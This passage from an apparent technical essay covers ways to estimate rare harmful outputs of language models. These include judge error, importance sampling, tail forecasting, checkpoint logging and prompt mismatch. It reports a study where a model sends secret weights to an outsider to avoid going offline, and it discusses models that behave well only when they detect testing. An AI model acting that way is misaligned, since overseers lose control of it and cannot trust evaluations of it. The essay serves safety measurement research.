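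Training changes how a model writes, so the judge may make different errors on the trained model, and false alarms would then not cancel in the comparison. Suppose the true rate stays at 1%, but the trained model's refusals are shorter and plainer, so the judge flags only 0.5% of harmless answers instead of 1%. The flagged share drops from 1.89% to 1.40%, which looks like an improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for two models can create such false differences, and advises reporting the judge's accuracy for each model. A test of safety training should therefore include human-labeled samples of answers from both before and after training.

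The error rates assumed here may be optimistic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with human labels on 6,442 answers from adversarial tests and finds that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. They mostly overstated how often attacks succeeded. If a judge did no better than chance, s and f would be equal and the correction would divide by zero, no matter how many answers were collected.

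### Estimating rates too low to sample

Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed by drawing answers from a source that produces harmful ones more often than the model does, then giving each harmful answer less weight to compensate. If the source is 1,000 times as likely as the model to write a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case.

Angell and colleagues use this method to estimate harmful mass. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which makes compliance more likely. They sample k answers from this version, whose probabilities are q, and calculate

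H(x) ≈ average of [ π(y | x) / q(y | x) ] × h(y)

where h(y) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates. It is unbiased in theory, but a limited sample can easily miss a kind of harmful answer that the real model writes if the altered model rarely writes it. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, but those samples are also unreliable for the rarest harm.

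#### Rare prompts

Harmful outputs can also be rare because very few prompts trigger them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of this problem. Their models always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. For eight artificial distributions of prompts, they asked how often the model would output a given token. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and established the true values by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

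Wu and Hilton compared two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. For importance sampling, they searched for prompts that produce the token and reweighted them. For activation extrapolation, they used the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts to estimate how often activations would reach the region that produces the token. In one version, they split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different prompts, which turned 65,536 samples into over four billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

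Importance sampling has a serious drawback for safety claims. When the search finds no prompt that triggers the output, the estimate is zero, which looks like perfect safety. Wu and Hilton also adjusted all their estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that a developer wouldn't have. They tested models of one to four layers, with prompts made of independently chosen tokens and outputs of one token, which is much simpler than a full-sized model giving harmful answers.

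In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test to evaluate a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If six steps each have a 10% chance given the one before, the whole chain has a chance of one in a million. The method works on activations, and each step moves them closer to producing the token. Its estimates were less biased than those of the recombination method, which tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. But because its errors were on the cautious side, the recombination method scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily, and a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer it. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models, so neither method has been shown to work on whole answers from large ones.

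#### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues took a different approach and forecast the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small test. For each test prompt, they measured the probability of the harmful behaviour and looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts grows. Their method assumes that, far enough into the tail, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. Here is an invented example with a factor of two thirds:

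| Number of prompts | Typical highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would show nothing worse than 1 in 10,000, yet the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.7%.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, the method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of scoring one fixed harmful sentence. In 75% of cases in that test, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

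The forecasts depend on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unusual prompts can change them a lot. They also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If neither problem arises, a developer could compare forecasts for the model before and after training, but a tenfold error would hide a halving of the risk.

### When a model makes neither choice

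A low rate of harm doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers refusing. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured the two separately for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave the model a goal that it could preserve only through a harmful action. In one scenario, it could avoid ten minutes offline by sending secret model weights to an outsider. A judge sorted each run into harmful action, refusal or neither. The harmful-action rate is then a product:

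P(harmful) = P(harmful or refusal) × P(harmful, given harmful or refusal)

The first factor is how often the model resolves the conflict at all, and the second is its relative preference for harm when it does. Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 conflicts in a simulated mailbox and ran each one 20 times in three versions. The factors in the last two rows follow from the differences they report:

| What the model had to work out | Resolved the conflict | Harmful share of those | Harmful-action rate |
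|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the prompt named the harmful action | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% |
| Which action would preserve the goal | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% |
| The same, after finding the facts in the mailbox | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

The model refused in about 13% of runs, produced the harmful outcome in 2.8%, and did neither in 84%. Reporting only the 2.8% might suggest that it nearly always refuses. If a more capable model resolved the conflict as often as in the first row, and the harmful share of resolved runs stayed at 17.6%, the harmful rate would rise to 13.5% without any change in relative preference.

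The factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the share of resolved runs from 20% to 80% and lowers the harmful share of those runs from 50% to 20%. The model now favours refusal much more strongly, but its harmful-action rate across all runs has risen from 10% to 16%.

Jaipersaud and Creager also compared response formats on the same 94 conflicts, this time with all the facts in a single prompt. When the model chose between two labelled options, the harmful option's label had an average probability of 37.5%. The model chose the harmful action 47.8% of the time when it described its next action in its own words, and 73.8% of the time when it issued a command to a software tool. In the scenario with the secret weights, the harmful label had a probability below 0.1% in every version of the prompt, but the model chose the harmful action in all ten written answers and all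 ten tool commands.

The difference between two label probabilities is the same kind of quantity as a margin, so here a margin strongly favoured refusal but the model's behaviour did not. Elsewhere in the study, the two agreed closely. When the researchers inserted a choice into the transcript and then asked for a matching kind of action, the model acted harmfully 98% of the time after the harmful choice and 3% after the refusal. A relative preference can therefore predict behaviour well in one format and badly in another, so finding out how well it predicts behaviour in the format people will use requires sampling in that format.

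The study covers one model and doesn't compare it before and after training. In a human check, the results matched the judge's on 25 of 30 mailbox runs, but on only 6 of 10 in the version where the model had to infer the harmful action. The exact rates are therefore less certain than the large gap between refusing and doing neither.

### What to log during training

A full count is too expensive to repeat at every stage of training, but smaller checks can reveal where probability is going. The most useful change is to log the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately instead of only their difference, and to sample some answers at each checkpoint. The combinations point to different problems:

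| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful answers in samples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely | Less likely | Fewer | Training is having the intended effect |
| Less likely | Less likely | Fewer | Other refusals have replaced the listed ones |
| Less likely | Less likely | More | Probability has moved from refusals to compliance |
| More likely | More likely | More or fewer | The two gradients overlap, and the refusal is gaining faster |
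| Unchanged | Less likely | Unchanged | Other harmful answers have replaced the listed ones |

The second row fits the DPO models in the *Suan* experiments and the third fits the SORRY-Bench runs, but only the samples distinguish the two rows. Logging the first few tokens of each response separately also helps, because they can account for all of a large change in the total.

A fall in harmful answers can have unwelcome causes. If the model also refuses more harmless requests, training has made it more reluctant in general. If its answers to ordinary questions are becoming incoherent, as happened with DPO at a very low β, it may be losing the ability to give harmful help. Developers should sample answers to harmless requests at the same checkpoints and score them for refusal and coherence. Answers to harmful requests should have a separate "incoherent" or "neither" label, so that such answers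 don't distort the rate of harmful ones.

Developers should also sort the samples by category of harm, although this makes the statistics harder. Dividing 30,000 clean answers equally among 14 categories raises the bound from 0.01% overall to about 0.14% for each category. Testing each category for a change at the 5% level gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has changed, assuming that the tests are independent. *evalci* includes standard corrections for multiple tests.

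Checkpoint samples are good for spotting large problems but shouldn't also serve as the final evidence. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 200 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest harmful answers, its low count is partly due to luck. The developer should count the chosen model's harmful answers again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Prompts outside the test

Even a perfect count applies only to the distribution of prompts the developer sampled. Suppose the rate on that distribution is below 1 in 10,000, but 1% of real prompts are of a kind the test never included, and the model gives harmful answers to half of those. The real rate is then at least 0.5%, 50 times the bound.

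A developer can allow for a limited mismatch between test prompts and real ones. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the rate of disallowed outputs in real use can't be more than ten times the test rate. But no such limit exists for prompts that the test could never have drawn, and attackers look for those prompts. Angell and colleagues used paraphrases to show that even innocent rewording can matter.

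Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being tested. Sampling more test prompts wouldn't reveal this if all of them contained those signs. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of harm over a distribution wide enough to include every prompt that could occur in deployment, however unlikely. That would require estimating the probabilities of extremely rare events in full-sized models, which current methods can't do.
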